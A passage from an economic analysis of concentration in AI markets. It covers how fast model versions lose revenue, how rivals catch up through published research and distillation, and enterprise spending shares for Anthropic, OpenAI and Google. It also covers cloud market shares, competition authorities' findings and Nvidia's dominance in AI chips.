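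A developer therefore has little time to earn back what it spent on a model. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, a month after launch, a version with a 60% profit margin before training costs must be selling at an annual rate of 2.6 to 3.1 times what it cost to train. For the $280 million training run in the earlier example, that rate is $730 million to $870 million a year.

### What a developer carries forward

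Developers decline much more slowly than their models, because they can use what they learned from one model to build the next. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model version loses 96% of its revenue share a year (3.2 log points), while a developer's lead in capability shrinks by only 39% to 50% (0.5 to 0.7 log points).

The second estimate comes from 47 occasions when a new release moved a developer up by at least 0.15 standard deviations relative to the five leading developers. On average, the developer gained 0.51 standard deviations in the month of the release. It still had 0.33 of that after six months and 0.20 after a year. The estimated rate of decline is imprecise, and when the researchers counted only larger jumps, they couldn't tell whether the lead shrank.

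One rate measures a loss of sales and the other a loss of capability, but we can make them more comparable by converting the lead into sales. With θ at 2.74, a lead of 0.51 multiplies sales by 4.0 and a lead of 0.20 multiplies them by 1.7. The drop in sales from the first to the second is about 0.85 log points in a year, still far less than 3.2.

The clearest example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose share collapsed within weeks of its successor's release while Anthropic remained the leading developer. Anthropic's share ranged from a third to two thirds during the period Zhang and colleagues studied. The company released eight of the 30 frontier versions in that time, and the median one came out a week after a rival's.

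By the formula above, a developer with 27% of the market that stopped releasing models would lose share at about 2 log points a year, which means losing nearly nine tenths of its share in the first year. The developer's accumulated knowledge is valuable only if it keeps using that knowledge to make new models.

### Evidence that rivals are catching up

In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen studied ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations on LM Arena, a public site where users compare answers from pairs of models. The ratings run from March 2024 to September 2026 and cover separate categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing.

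For 12 developers with enough releases, the researchers compared how far each one trailed the best rival in a category with how much its next release improved there. A 10-point larger gap was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers and strongest among weaker models. Some catching up would appear by chance, because a model with an unluckily low rating will usually have a successor with a higher one. The researchers checked for this and concluded that noise alone couldn't explain the pattern.

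A follower that speeds up may still not close the gap, because the leader improves too. But between July 2024 and September 2026, the leading model's margin over the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%, and its margin over the fiftieth fell by 66%. If the leader had started 100 points ahead of the tenth-ranked model, its chance of giving the better answer would have fallen from 64% to 57%.

Part of this narrowing may come from the growing number of models. If developers each release several similar models, tenth place will be closer to the top even if nobody has caught up. However, the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold. A more serious limitation is that LM Arena's ratings come from people comparing individual answers, and models that seem almost equal on a single question can still differ greatly on a job with 100 steps.

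Zhang and colleagues found a similar trend with benchmark scores. The gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations between early 2024 and May 2026. At the frontier's average rate of progress, that gap shrank from about nine months to four and a half.

### Why narrower gaps can leave shares unequal

The ratio of two developers' sales depends on θ multiplied by the gap in capability, so even a small gap can produce a large difference in sales if θ is large.

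In an example from Zhang and colleagues, three equally capable developers each have 27% of the market, and other suppliers have the rest. If one of them gets 0.3 standard deviations ahead, which is about three and a half months of progress, its share rises to 46% and its two rivals fall to 20% each. If the lead then shrinks by 53%, as the margin on LM Arena did, the leader's share falls to 35% and its rivals' shares rise to 24% each. In the extreme case where every buyer chooses the best value, the leader would charge less as its lead shrank but would keep the whole market.

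OpenRouter's usage spread across more developers as the gaps narrowed. The formula predicts this if θ stays about the same, although differences in price and in what each model does best could also have contributed.

Market shares also affect how much developers want to catch up. In the same example, a developer that falls 0.3 standard deviations behind sees its share drop 13 percentage points, from 27% to 14%, whereas getting equally far ahead would add 19 points. This makes matching rivals less attractive than either trying to overtake them or saving the money. When Zhang and colleagues simulated developers that could adjust their investment gradually, a developer 0.3 standard deviations behind invested almost nothing, so the leader's position became more secure.

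They also simulated two developers that choose each month whether to release a new model. The lead changed hands several times a year whenever the developers settled into a stable pattern. But the simulation assumes that either developer can reach the frontier by paying for a release. A leader with better researchers or secret methods would be harder to overtake.

### How followers close the gap

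A follower can catch up most easily by using published research. OpenAI and Anthropic both built their models on the transformer, which Google had described in a published paper. AI may be making published work easier to copy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test called CORE-Bench, in which a model receives the code and data behind a paper and has to reproduce its results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and 15 months later the test was too easy to be useful.

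Secrecy limits this channel, as Anthropic's redactions suggest, but researchers who change jobs take what they know with them, though not their old employer's chips or customers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example. A new employee can tell a company that is behind which experiments failed. This information often doesn't appear in papers, and it can save the company a lot of computing power.

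*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, centrally argues that followers may also catch up because the leader's extra compute improves its model less and less. Suppose two developers both start with an avoidable error of 100 in predicting text, and every tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the remaining avoidable error. In each round, the follower increases its compute tenfold and the leader a hundredfold.

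| Round | Follower's error | Leader's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 49 | 21 |
| 2 | 49 | 24 | 25 |
| 5 | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.1 | 3 |

The gap widens at first and then shrinks, even though the leader uses 100,000 times as much compute as the follower by the fifth round. But the leader's error in that round is a sixth of the follower's. If mistakes on real jobs fell in the same proportion, the leader could do jobs about six times as long as the follower could. The argument therefore works best for tasks where a model only has to be good enough. It also assumes that developers keep training models to predict the same kind of text, so it says less about gains from new training methods.

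Distillation lets a follower learn from the leader's product. The follower sends many requests to the leader's model, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. It doesn't have to work out how to produce good answers itself, though it still needs a reasonably capable model to start with. The leader can restrict suspicious accounts, but it can't sell answers without showing them to customers.

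It's hard to measure how much distillation has helped followers. It may partly explain why the open-weight gap has narrowed, but published methods and better use of compute would also have narrowed it.

A follower can distil only a model it has access to, so distillation by itself is more likely to shorten a lead than to put a new developer in front. The leader could delay its rivals by using its best model only for internal research, but it would give up sales during the months when that model was worth most.

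## Market shares of AI models in 2025 and 2026

Usage on OpenRouter has spread across more model developers as the gaps between them have narrowed. But spending by American companies that pay for models by the token has become more concentrated, and more than half of it now goes to Anthropic.

### Spending by American companies

Menlo Ventures estimates how much companies spend on API access, which lets them connect their own software to a model and pay for what they use.

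| Share of enterprise API spending | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| Others | 12% | 5% |
| HHI of the three named developers | 2,770 | 4,067 |
| Effective number of firms | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The effective number of firms for 2025 is above three because the calculation treats the other 12% of the market as many tiny firms. If a single company held the entire remainder each year, the HHI would be 2,914 in 2025 and 4,092 in 2026, so concentration rose regardless of how the remainder was divided.

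Menlo estimates that total enterprise spending on using AI grew from $33 billion to an annual rate of $177 billion. If API spending grew as fast, Google's API sales more than doubled even though its share fell by more than half.

The market was also concentrated in 2023, with a different leader. According to *While Google and OpenAI battle for model dominance, Anthropic is quietly winning*, Menlo put OpenAI's 2023 market share at 50% and Anthropic's at 12%. Those two shares alone give an HHI of 2,644, close to the 2025 figure.

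The reliability of these numbers depends on the surveys behind them. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, reports that Morning Consult polled nearly 400 American decision-makers for Menlo between September 8 and 26. Dubach, in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, reports that Menlo and a research firm surveyed 495 IT decision-makers in November 2025 for the previous report. Menlo Ventures' *State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) combined those answers with a model that estimates the size of the market by adding up its parts. Dubach quotes Menlo's original estimate for 2025 as $37 billion. Menlo now gives $33 billion, though the two figures may not cover the same spending.

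Menlo's stake in Anthropic is one reason for caution. The small sample is another, because a few companies do most of the spending.

Kharazian (2026), lead economist at the spending-management company Ramp, found in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 1% of Ramp's business customers provide 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic earn from all of Ramp's business customers. A random sample of 400 such businesses would include about four of these big spenders, and they would largely determine the result. Menlo's respondents work at larger companies and its market model may correct some of the error, but part of Google's drop could still come from which companies happened to answer.

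*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from another venture capital firm, a16z, put OpenAI's share of enterprise spending at about 56%, twice Menlo's 2025 figure. Its respondents expected Anthropic and Google to keep gaining in 2026. The a16z figure may include staff subscriptions, which API spending leaves out.

In Menlo's 2026 figures, open-weight models accounted for 19% of the tokens companies used but only 4% of their spending. 岳 gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open-weight models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19% of tokens would account for 4.2% of spending, which is consistent with Menlo's figure.

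Spending on open-weight models is about as concentrated as spending on all models. Kimi, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 61% of it, followed by DeepSeek with 15%, GLM with 11%, Meta's Llama with 7% and Alibaba's Qwen with 3%. These shares give an HHI of about 4,125. Llama had 9% of all enterprise use in mid-2025, according to BigDATAwire. If it now sells at the average open-weight price, its share is now little more than 1%.

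### Why use of OpenRouter has spread out

In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen found the opposite trend on OpenRouter. The effective number of developers, calculated from each one's share of tokens, rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

Counting tokens instead of dollars can produce a difference this large. Suppose one developer sells 20 million tokens at $10 per million, and eight others each sell 10 million at $0.50 per million. Measured by tokens, the market has 8.3 effective firms. Measured by spending, the leader has 83% of the market, and there are only 1.4 effective firms. If more low-priced developers enter while the leader raises its revenue, the effective number of firms can rise when measured by tokens and fall when measured by spending.

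OpenRouter's spending figures are closer to Menlo's. In the week of September 7, OpenRouter's customers spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024, according to *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026). Anthropic therefore had less than half of spending on the platform that week, compared with 55% in the survey Menlo commissioned the same month.

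The buyers also differ. Marshall points out that OpenRouter's data omit many purchases by large enterprises, and that more than half of its use comes from outside the United States. Easy switching should make OpenRouter the more concentrated market, but its customers can also choose the cheapest adequate model for each job, which spreads tokens across more models.

They do care about quality, though. Of the tokens that Raman, Fang and Chen could match to a rating, 70% went to models within 150 points of the leader on LM Arena. But 150 points is a wide gap, since a model that far behind the leader gives the better answer only 30% of the time.

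The two comparisons also cover different periods. Menlo's starts in late 2025, while the OpenRouter data start in January 2025, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone dominated paid sales. Some of the later spread in sales may reflect the end of that unusual period.

### Counting customers instead of dollars

Ramp counts how many of its customers pay each developer. According to Benaich (2026) in *AI adoption in 2026*, the sample covers more than 85,000 American businesses, and any payment during the month is enough for a business to be counted. A company that spends $20 therefore counts as much as one that spends $2 million.

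In October 2025, 35.8% of these businesses paid OpenAI and 14.3% paid Anthropic, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025). Kharazian reports that by October 2026, OpenAI's share had risen to 40.6%, but Anthropic had overtaken it with 44.8%.

The size of the change is less certain than its direction. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* puts adoption at 34.4% for Anthropic and 32.3% for OpenAI in April 2026. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) puts it at 41% and 39% in May. Both companies are unlikely to have gained almost seven percentage points in the same month, so Ramp probably changed its sample or method.

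These percentages are not market shares, because a business can pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. In October, 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI, but the figures for the two companies add up to 85.4%. At least 28.6% of businesses must therefore have paid both, which is about half of those that paid for AI.

Kharazian, in *Anthropic's breakout month*, put the overlap at 16%, up from 8% a year before. He offered two explanations: different teams might prefer different models, or companies might be trying a second developer before settling on one. In the second case, the overlap would eventually shrink. So far it has grown, although the apparent change in Ramp's data may account for some of the increase.

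Customers who already pay two developers can shift a lot of spending to the better model without changing either developer's customer count. In October, spending on tokens grew by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, while Anthropic's share of businesses as customers grew by 1.1 percentage points and OpenAI's did not grow. SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, had the fastest growth in customers, from 4.1% of businesses to 6.3% in a month.

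### A different order among agent platforms

In its August 2026 survey, VentureBeat asked companies which platform they mainly use to run AI agents. These platforms control which agents run, what each agent can access and what happens when a step fails. Marshall reports that of the 162 companies that named a platform, 33% chose OpenAI's, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's.

Anthropic's figure is low partly because only 38% of the companies that used its platform made it their main one, compared with 69% for OpenAI's. But 36 companies were considering Anthropic's platform for the coming year, while 45 already used it.

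The survey gives every company equal weight, and Marshall says the respondents chose to take part and were mostly mid-sized companies outside the technology industry. Such a sample leaves out the people Anthropic's revenue depends on heavily. In Ramp's October data, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department.

The leading company in the survey also changed repeatedly, from Microsoft in April and May to Anthropic in June, back to Microsoft in July, and then to OpenAI in August. Companies rarely replace this kind of software every month, so most of these shifts probably come from changes in who responded.

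### Revenue as a check

Company accounts avoid the problems of surveys but have others. Anthropic's revenue in the table comes from its securities filing, as reported by Rijo. OpenAI's comes from 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), which cites Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | About $3.8 billion | 26% |
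| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | About $6.7 billion | 63% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | 63% |

The table overstates Anthropic's lead. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that when a cloud company sells access to Claude, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, including the part the cloud company keeps. OpenAI counts only its own share of some partners' sales.

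The table also combines revenue from businesses and consumers. Businesses provided about half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter, or about $5 billion. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* puts the business share of Anthropic's revenue at roughly 80%, or $13.6 billion if that share still held. Anthropic would then have 73% of the two companies' business revenue, compared with 64% of their combined API spending in Menlo's figures. The two estimates would match if OpenAI's partners booked another $2.6 billion of its business sales.

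The accounts support Menlo's ranking but fit its totals less well. Menlo estimates that companies spend a combined $122.7 billion a year with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's business revenue for the quarter, multiplied by four, is $54 billion, and OpenAI was selling to businesses at a rate of about $25 billion a year by the end of September. That leaves more than $40 billion, which seems a lot for Google, even allowing for partners' sales and growth during the quarter.

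Anthropic seems to have gained share mostly because its existing customers greatly increased their use of AI, and less by taking customers from rivals. According to the filing, its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that its customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Total revenue for the quarter was about 12 times as high as a year before. If the two figures are comparable, existing customers provided almost three quarters of revenue.

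OpenAI is ahead among consumers. By the same rough split, it took in about $5 billion from them in the third quarter, compared with $3.4 billion for Anthropic. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users. Google's Gemini is harder to compare because Google often includes it in larger subscriptions, and most people who use chatbots pay nothing. The Smith School found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all growing in April 2026, which is consistent with none of them having yet taken the consumer market from the others.

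### Did the best model gain the most?

Menlo explains its figures by saying that companies spend more on more capable models. 岳 writes that Deedy Das, a partner at the firm, told reporters that companies spend most of their AI model budgets on the strongest models, but that no developer's lead is permanent.

In 2023 this was plainly true, since OpenAI had both the best model and half of enterprise spending.

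The following year fits less well. OpenAI and Google had the two top-rated models in November 2024, yet Anthropic doubled its share of enterprise spending that year, from 12% to 24%. Its models were popular with programmers, so a test of programming might have predicted the result better than a general rating did. But if we choose the test after seeing who gained, capability will always seem to explain the outcome.

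Anthropic's strongest growth came after it released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which could do much longer jobs than earlier models. Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue rose by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026. We would expect this if buyers were choosing a model that could finish jobs others couldn't, though OpenAI released a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, at about the same time as Opus 4.6.

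The third quarter offers the best evidence of a reversal. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's models went through a rough patch in practical quality compared with its rivals', and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 47%, while OpenAI's business revenue doubled. By the rough split above, Anthropic's share of the two companies' business revenue fell from 79% to 73%.

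Capability was far from the only thing that changed, however:

- The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits aggressive price cuts and a focus on agents as well as new models.
- Kitson reports that Anthropic's Fable model suffered from its high price and from a rule that Anthropic would keep customers' data for 30 days.
- The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* describes Anthropic refusing discounts to customers who had used up the tokens they bought, which gave OpenAI an opening.
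- Anthropic was rationing Fable for part of the quarter.

Any of these could have sent customers to OpenAI even if the two companies' models had been equally good. Mowshowitz's evidence of weaker quality includes people's dislike of several versions of Opus, which is partly a description of demand rather than an independent explanation of it.

Market shares also respond slowly. Menlo's September survey still found Anthropic well ahead during its difficult quarter, because a company that spends heavily on one developer's model rarely moves everything at once. A test of the theory should therefore look at changes in share soon after a release, since the share itself reflects several years of earlier releases.

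### What happened to Google

The market-share formula gives the capability gap that would explain Google's fall. With θ at 2.74 and equal prices, Google's 2025 sales imply that its models were 0.24 standard deviations behind Anthropic's, or about three months of frontier progress. Its 2026 sales imply a gap of 0.66 standard deviations, or about eight months. If half of all customers can't switch, so that θ is about 1.3, the gap would have to grow from six months to sixteen.

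A drop that large should be obvious in test scores, but general ratings show little sign of it. More developers were close to LM Arena's leader in September 2026 than two years earlier. In late 2025, Google's models also led in just over half of the categories of use on OpenRouter, where customers could easily have switched to another developer's models.

A weakness in programming is a more plausible explanation. Raman, Fang and Chen found that Google's models were better at creative writing and long conversations than their overall ratings would suggest, and worse at coding and mathematics. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did not show this pattern. Google could therefore keep up on average while falling behind in the work that companies spend the most on.

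Its rivals also sold the main programming products. Menlo estimates that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex took $24 billion of the $34 billion that companies spent on AI coding applications, up from about $1 billion a year earlier. Their success depends on good models, but also on the software around the models and how early each company started selling it.

A lack of distribution is a poor explanation, because Google sells cloud computing and office software to many companies. API spending may instead leave out some of Google's customers, since a company can use Gemini inside Google's office software without buying API access. Microsoft's share of API spending is too small for Menlo to name it, yet Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), a July survey of 3,003 American decision-makers, found that its Copilot assistant had the widest adoption at large companies. Google's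 24% in the survey of agent platforms also suggests that it does better among ordinary mid-sized companies than among the heaviest buyers of tokens.

This evidence makes it more likely that Google missed the growth in AI programming than that its models fell eight months behind in general. Survey error may also explain some of the drop.

### What a proper test would need

Menlo estimates each developer's share about once a year, and the leader has changed only once in those estimates. Too much else changes in a year to estimate θ from these figures. A better test would track the same companies' tokens and spending month by month, including purchases under contract.

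Such a study would also need a measure of capability on the jobs those companies do, chosen before anyone knew which developer had gained. It would need the prices customers paid after discounts, and the researchers would need to know when a developer was short of chips. Without knowing about shortages, they could mistake sales lost to rationing for sales lost because of the model's quality.

Cloud companies that sell several developers' models probably have the most suitable records, since their customers include the large enterprises that OpenRouter misses. The most informative cases would be releases that came early or late for reasons unrelated to demand, such as a technical fault. A model that gains a lead of 0.25 standard deviations should roughly double its sales relative to its rival's if θ is 2.74, but increase them by only 38% if θ is 1.3. With enough releases, monthly records could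 be used to distinguish between these two values.

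## Concentration in cloud computing and AI chips

Cloud companies sell access to AI models, but most of their business is renting out computers and storage. Data centres and chips are rival capital, meaning that capacity used by one customer is unavailable to others at the same time. If markets became concentrated mainly because their products are non-rival, both cloud computing and AI chips should be less concentrated than AI models. Cloud computing is less concentrated, but AI chips are not.

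### Cloud shares since 2021

The three largest cloud providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. The table uses estimates from Synergy Research Group, which tracks companies' spending on cloud infrastructure worldwide.

| Third quarter | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Market size | HHI of the three | Effective number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 33% | 20% | 10% | $45 billion | 1,589 | 6.3 |
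| 2024 | 31% | 20% | 13% | $84 billion | 1,530 | 6.5 |
| 2025 | 29% | 20% | 13% | $107 billion | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| 2026 | 26% | 19% | 16% | $168 billion | 1,293 | 7.7 |

The first three rows come from Synergy Research Group's *Amazon, Microsoft & Google Grab the Big Numbers* (2021), *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3* (2024) and *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). The latest figures come from Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026), which also gives the shares of smaller providers. Including those with at least 2% raises the 2026 HHI to about 1,350. The comparable HHI for American companies' spending on model APIs is about 4,070, and it rose in a year when cloud computing became less concentrated.

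Small changes in the table mean little because Synergy revises its figures. In 2024 it moved some of Azure's revenue into another category, which lowered Microsoft's share. The shares it first published for the third quarter of 2024 add up to 64% for the three companies, but it later put their combined share at 62%. Amazon's decline is too large and steady to result from such revisions.

Worldwide totals can also make a market look less concentrated than it is for a particular customer. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that Microsoft and AWS each had 30–40% of basic computing and storage across Britain and the European Economic Area in 2024, while Google had 5–10%. Those ranges imply an HHI between about 1,800 and 3,400. The market for tools to build and run software in the cloud was less concentrated, with Microsoft at 20–30% and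 AWS at 10–20%.

### Why the ranking rarely changes

AWS has been the largest cloud provider for well over a decade, and Microsoft has been second for years. When the market was worth about $6 billion a quarter, Mission Critical's *Quarterly Cloud Service Revenues Top $6B As Growth Rate Increases* named AWS, Microsoft, IBM and Google as the leaders. IBM now has about 1% of the market, but the other three are still the largest providers.

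Leadership in AI models changes much faster. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in enterprise API spending within about two years, and the OECD found that developers typically stay among the best offers at any given price for only a few months.

The CMA found that less than 1% of cloud customers switch provider each year. If customers were all the same size, the leader would lose less than one percentage point of market share a year to switching, even if every customer who switched was leaving it. Most changes in share therefore have to come from new spending.

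Synergy's figures imply that quarterly cloud spending grew by about $61 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. Amazon and Google each won about 21% of that growth, and Microsoft won 17%. Amazon's lead over Google comes almost entirely from business it already had a year earlier.

Smaller providers won the remaining 41%. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, entered the top ten in late 2025 with more than $1.5 billion in quarterly cloud revenue, up from almost none two years earlier, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Its growth doesn't necessarily put much pressure on AWS. The CMA concluded that rented AI chips are not a substitute for ordinary cloud services, so a bank that keeps its records on AWS can't move them to a company that only rents out chips.

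### Does market share follow capital spending?

*AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) describes all three leaders as short of capacity in October 2026. When every provider is short of capacity, the one that builds more should sell more, so this is a good time to test whether sales follow spending.

A company builds its capacity over many years, so a single year's spending should be compared with new sales rather than total sales. The next table compares 2025 spending, from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, with Haranas's figures for the growth in quarterly revenue from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026.

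| Company | Capital spending in 2025 | Share of the three's spending | Growth in quarterly cloud revenue | Share of the three's growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS only) | $96.5 billion | 32% | $13.0 billion | 33% |
| Microsoft | $118.0 billion | 39% | $10.8 billion | 27% |
| Google | $91.5 billion | 30% | $15.5 billion | 39% |

Amazon's new revenue was almost exactly in proportion to its spending. Google's was higher relative to its spending and Microsoft's was lower, but only Amazon reports its cloud spending separately. Microsoft and Google also buy chips for their own products, such as Microsoft's office software and Google's search engine, and Google's cloud revenue includes office software. The spending figures leave out many data centres rented under ordinary leases, so Epoch AI notes that they understate how much capacity the companies are adding.

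Spending can also come long before sales, because a provider that is expanding quickly has to pay for data centres before it can rent them out. Oracle spent 3.7 times as much on infrastructure per dollar of revenue as AWS in 2025, but its market share rose by only about one percentage point over the following year.

Three companies and one year of growth are weak evidence. Companies also build more when they expect more customers, so even if spending and sales matched, that wouldn't prove that the spending caused the sales. But this data doesn't look like a market where a small advantage wins most of the new business.

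AWS, Google and Microsoft are all still building quickly. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that AWS and Google each spent about $51 billion in the third quarter of 2026, roughly twice as much as a year before. Microsoft lowered its planned spending for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

### What competition authorities found

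The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in July 2025 that competition in cloud services was not working well. AWS and Microsoft had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. Large providers had lower average costs than small ones, and much of what a new competitor spent on data centres would be a sunk cost. The CMA calculated that if prices were 5% above those in a well-functioning market, British customers would overpay by about £500 million a year.

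Switching costs made concentration in cloud computing worse. Cloud providers charge egress fees when customers move data out, and software written for one cloud often needs changes to run on another. Staff also have to learn the new system.

Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on cloud services and could save $100,000 a year by moving. If egress fees would cost it $50,000 and adapting its software $200,000, it would need two and a half years to recover the cost, or two years without the egress fees. Many customers in this position would stay with their provider even if there were no fees.

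The CMA's other main concern was software licensing. Many companies depend on Microsoft products such as Windows Server, and Microsoft sometimes charged AWS and Google more for this software than it charged customers who ran it on Azure. It also didn't let these rivals offer some products at all. A cloud provider can lose a customer this way even if its computers are better and cheaper. The CMA did not find that discounts for committing to a level of spending or free credits for new customers were harming competition.

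The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would allow it to impose binding rules. Instead, the CMA's board accepted voluntary changes in March 2026. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), the two companies agreed to drop egress fees for British customers who switch providers, lower them for customers who use several clouds, and connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. Tech Policy Press reports that critics said the decision did too little about the structure of the market.

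The CMA had seen no material progress on licensing, so it opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software. In October it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software. Its *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of February 13, 2027 for a final decision.

The European Union went further on cloud services. Its Digital Markets Act imposes duties on large platforms that it calls gatekeepers. On December 8, 2026, the European Commission announced the first cloud computing gatekeepers in *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*. Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers* reports that the Commission found that proprietary technical features made it hard to switch, and that it gave the companies six months to comply. Neither company met the law's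 numerical thresholds, so the Commission relied on other evidence, such as lock-in and the companies' long-standing positions.

In 2025 the CMA found that AI played only a limited role in customers' choice of cloud provider, though it expected this to change. Eleven months later, the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) called AI tools and partnerships "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". Both findings could have been right at the time, because AI demand grew a great deal between them.

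### How Nvidia dominates a physical market

Nvidia's market share is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that physical products lead to proportional shares. Nvidia sells graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do much of the world's AI computing. The OECD cites an estimate that Nvidia had 90% of the GPU market in 2023, which implies an HHI of at least 8,100, about twice the current figure for model APIs.

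That estimate is three years old. It also leaves out chips that aren't GPUs, such as the TPUs Google designs for AI, so Nvidia's share of all AI chips would have been lower. Nvidia's position was still strong in March 2026, when S&P Global (2026) described AI chips as largely dominated by Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD.

Nvidia can grow so large partly because it designs chips and pays other companies to make them, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, which also makes chips for AMD. A firm that relies on its own factories can't sell more than they make. But when two chip designers share a manufacturer and customers want more of one design, the manufacturer can make more of it and less of the other.

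Suppose a wafer, the disc of silicon from which a manufacturer cuts chips, yields $200,000 worth of chips with Nvidia's design and $150,000 worth with a competitor's. If other costs are the same, Nvidia can pay the manufacturer up to $50,000 more per wafer. Because designs are non-rival, Nvidia can use the same one on every wafer the factory can process, and so could outbid the competitor for all of the factory's limited capacity. A manufacturer that sold all its capacity to the highest bidder would then make only Nvidia's chips.

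Chip manufacturers have reasons not to depend on a single customer, but they sign contracts well in advance, so a rival with a suddenly better chip may have to wait for capacity that Nvidia has already booked. Memory and packaging, the step that joins memory to the processor, can also be in short supply. Access to manufacturing protects Nvidia's lead, but it can't easily explain how Nvidia got ahead, because AMD could use the same manufacturer.

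Software is another non-rival advantage. Programmers have spent years writing AI software with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which works only with Nvidia's chips. This is also a switching cost, but it matters much less to the largest buyers. Suppose a rival's chips are 20% cheaper and adapting to them costs $20 million:

- A company that buys $10 million of chips a year would save $2 million a year, so it would need ten years to recover the cost.
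- A cloud company that buys $10 billion a year would save $2 billion a year and recover the cost in about four days.

This helps explain why the strongest challenge to Nvidia comes from its largest customers. Amazon and Google design their own AI chips, and S&P Global reports that Microsoft introduced its second-generation chip, the Maia 200, in January. Google has also started selling complete systems built on its TPUs. Fitzgerald quotes Google as saying that building up inventory for these sales contributed to its negative cash flow in the third quarter.

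Nvidia's advantages reinforce one another, so nobody can say exactly how much of its market share comes from each. A better design attracts more orders, which let Nvidia reserve more manufacturing capacity and give programmers more reason to use CUDA. The OECD also lists learning by doing and the slow response of chip supply to demand among the causes of concentration in hardware. Design and software probably account for most of Nvidia's lead, while access to manufacturing affects how quickly a competitor could reduce it.

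Rivals' sales and prices during a shortage could separate these causes. If AMD could sell every chip it could get made, at prices close to Nvidia's for the same performance, manufacturing would be the main limit on its share. If it had to offer large discounts or had unsold chips, customers must prefer Nvidia's design or software.

### How cloud companies and model developers depend on each other

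Model developers are major customers of the cloud companies. The CMA found that only a few customers rented AI chips in the cloud in 2025, and that most of them were developers. Cloud companies also own stakes in these customers. Korinek and Vipra report that Microsoft had provided almost $14 billion to OpenAI by November 2024, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic.

A cloud company can afford to invest more than an ordinary investor because some of the money comes back. Suppose it invests $10 billion in a developer that spends all of it on the investor's cloud. If providing that computing costs $6 billion, the stake has cost the cloud company $6 billion. An investor without data centres would pay the full $10 billion for the same stake. The cloud company only has this advantage if it couldn't have sold the capacity to someone else, so the advantage shrinks when chips are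 scarce.

These deals can also affect shares of the cloud market. Google's gain of three percentage points in the past year is worth about $5 billion a quarter at the market's current size. Anthropic spends about twice that on computing power and infrastructure, so it could noticeably shift those shares by changing suppliers.

Such partnerships have probably spread market share in AI models among a few developers. Each large cloud company has a reason to support a strong developer, to avoid relying on a competitor's model. Money from Amazon and Google probably helped Anthropic catch up with OpenAI, and Google can also fund its own developer from its other businesses.

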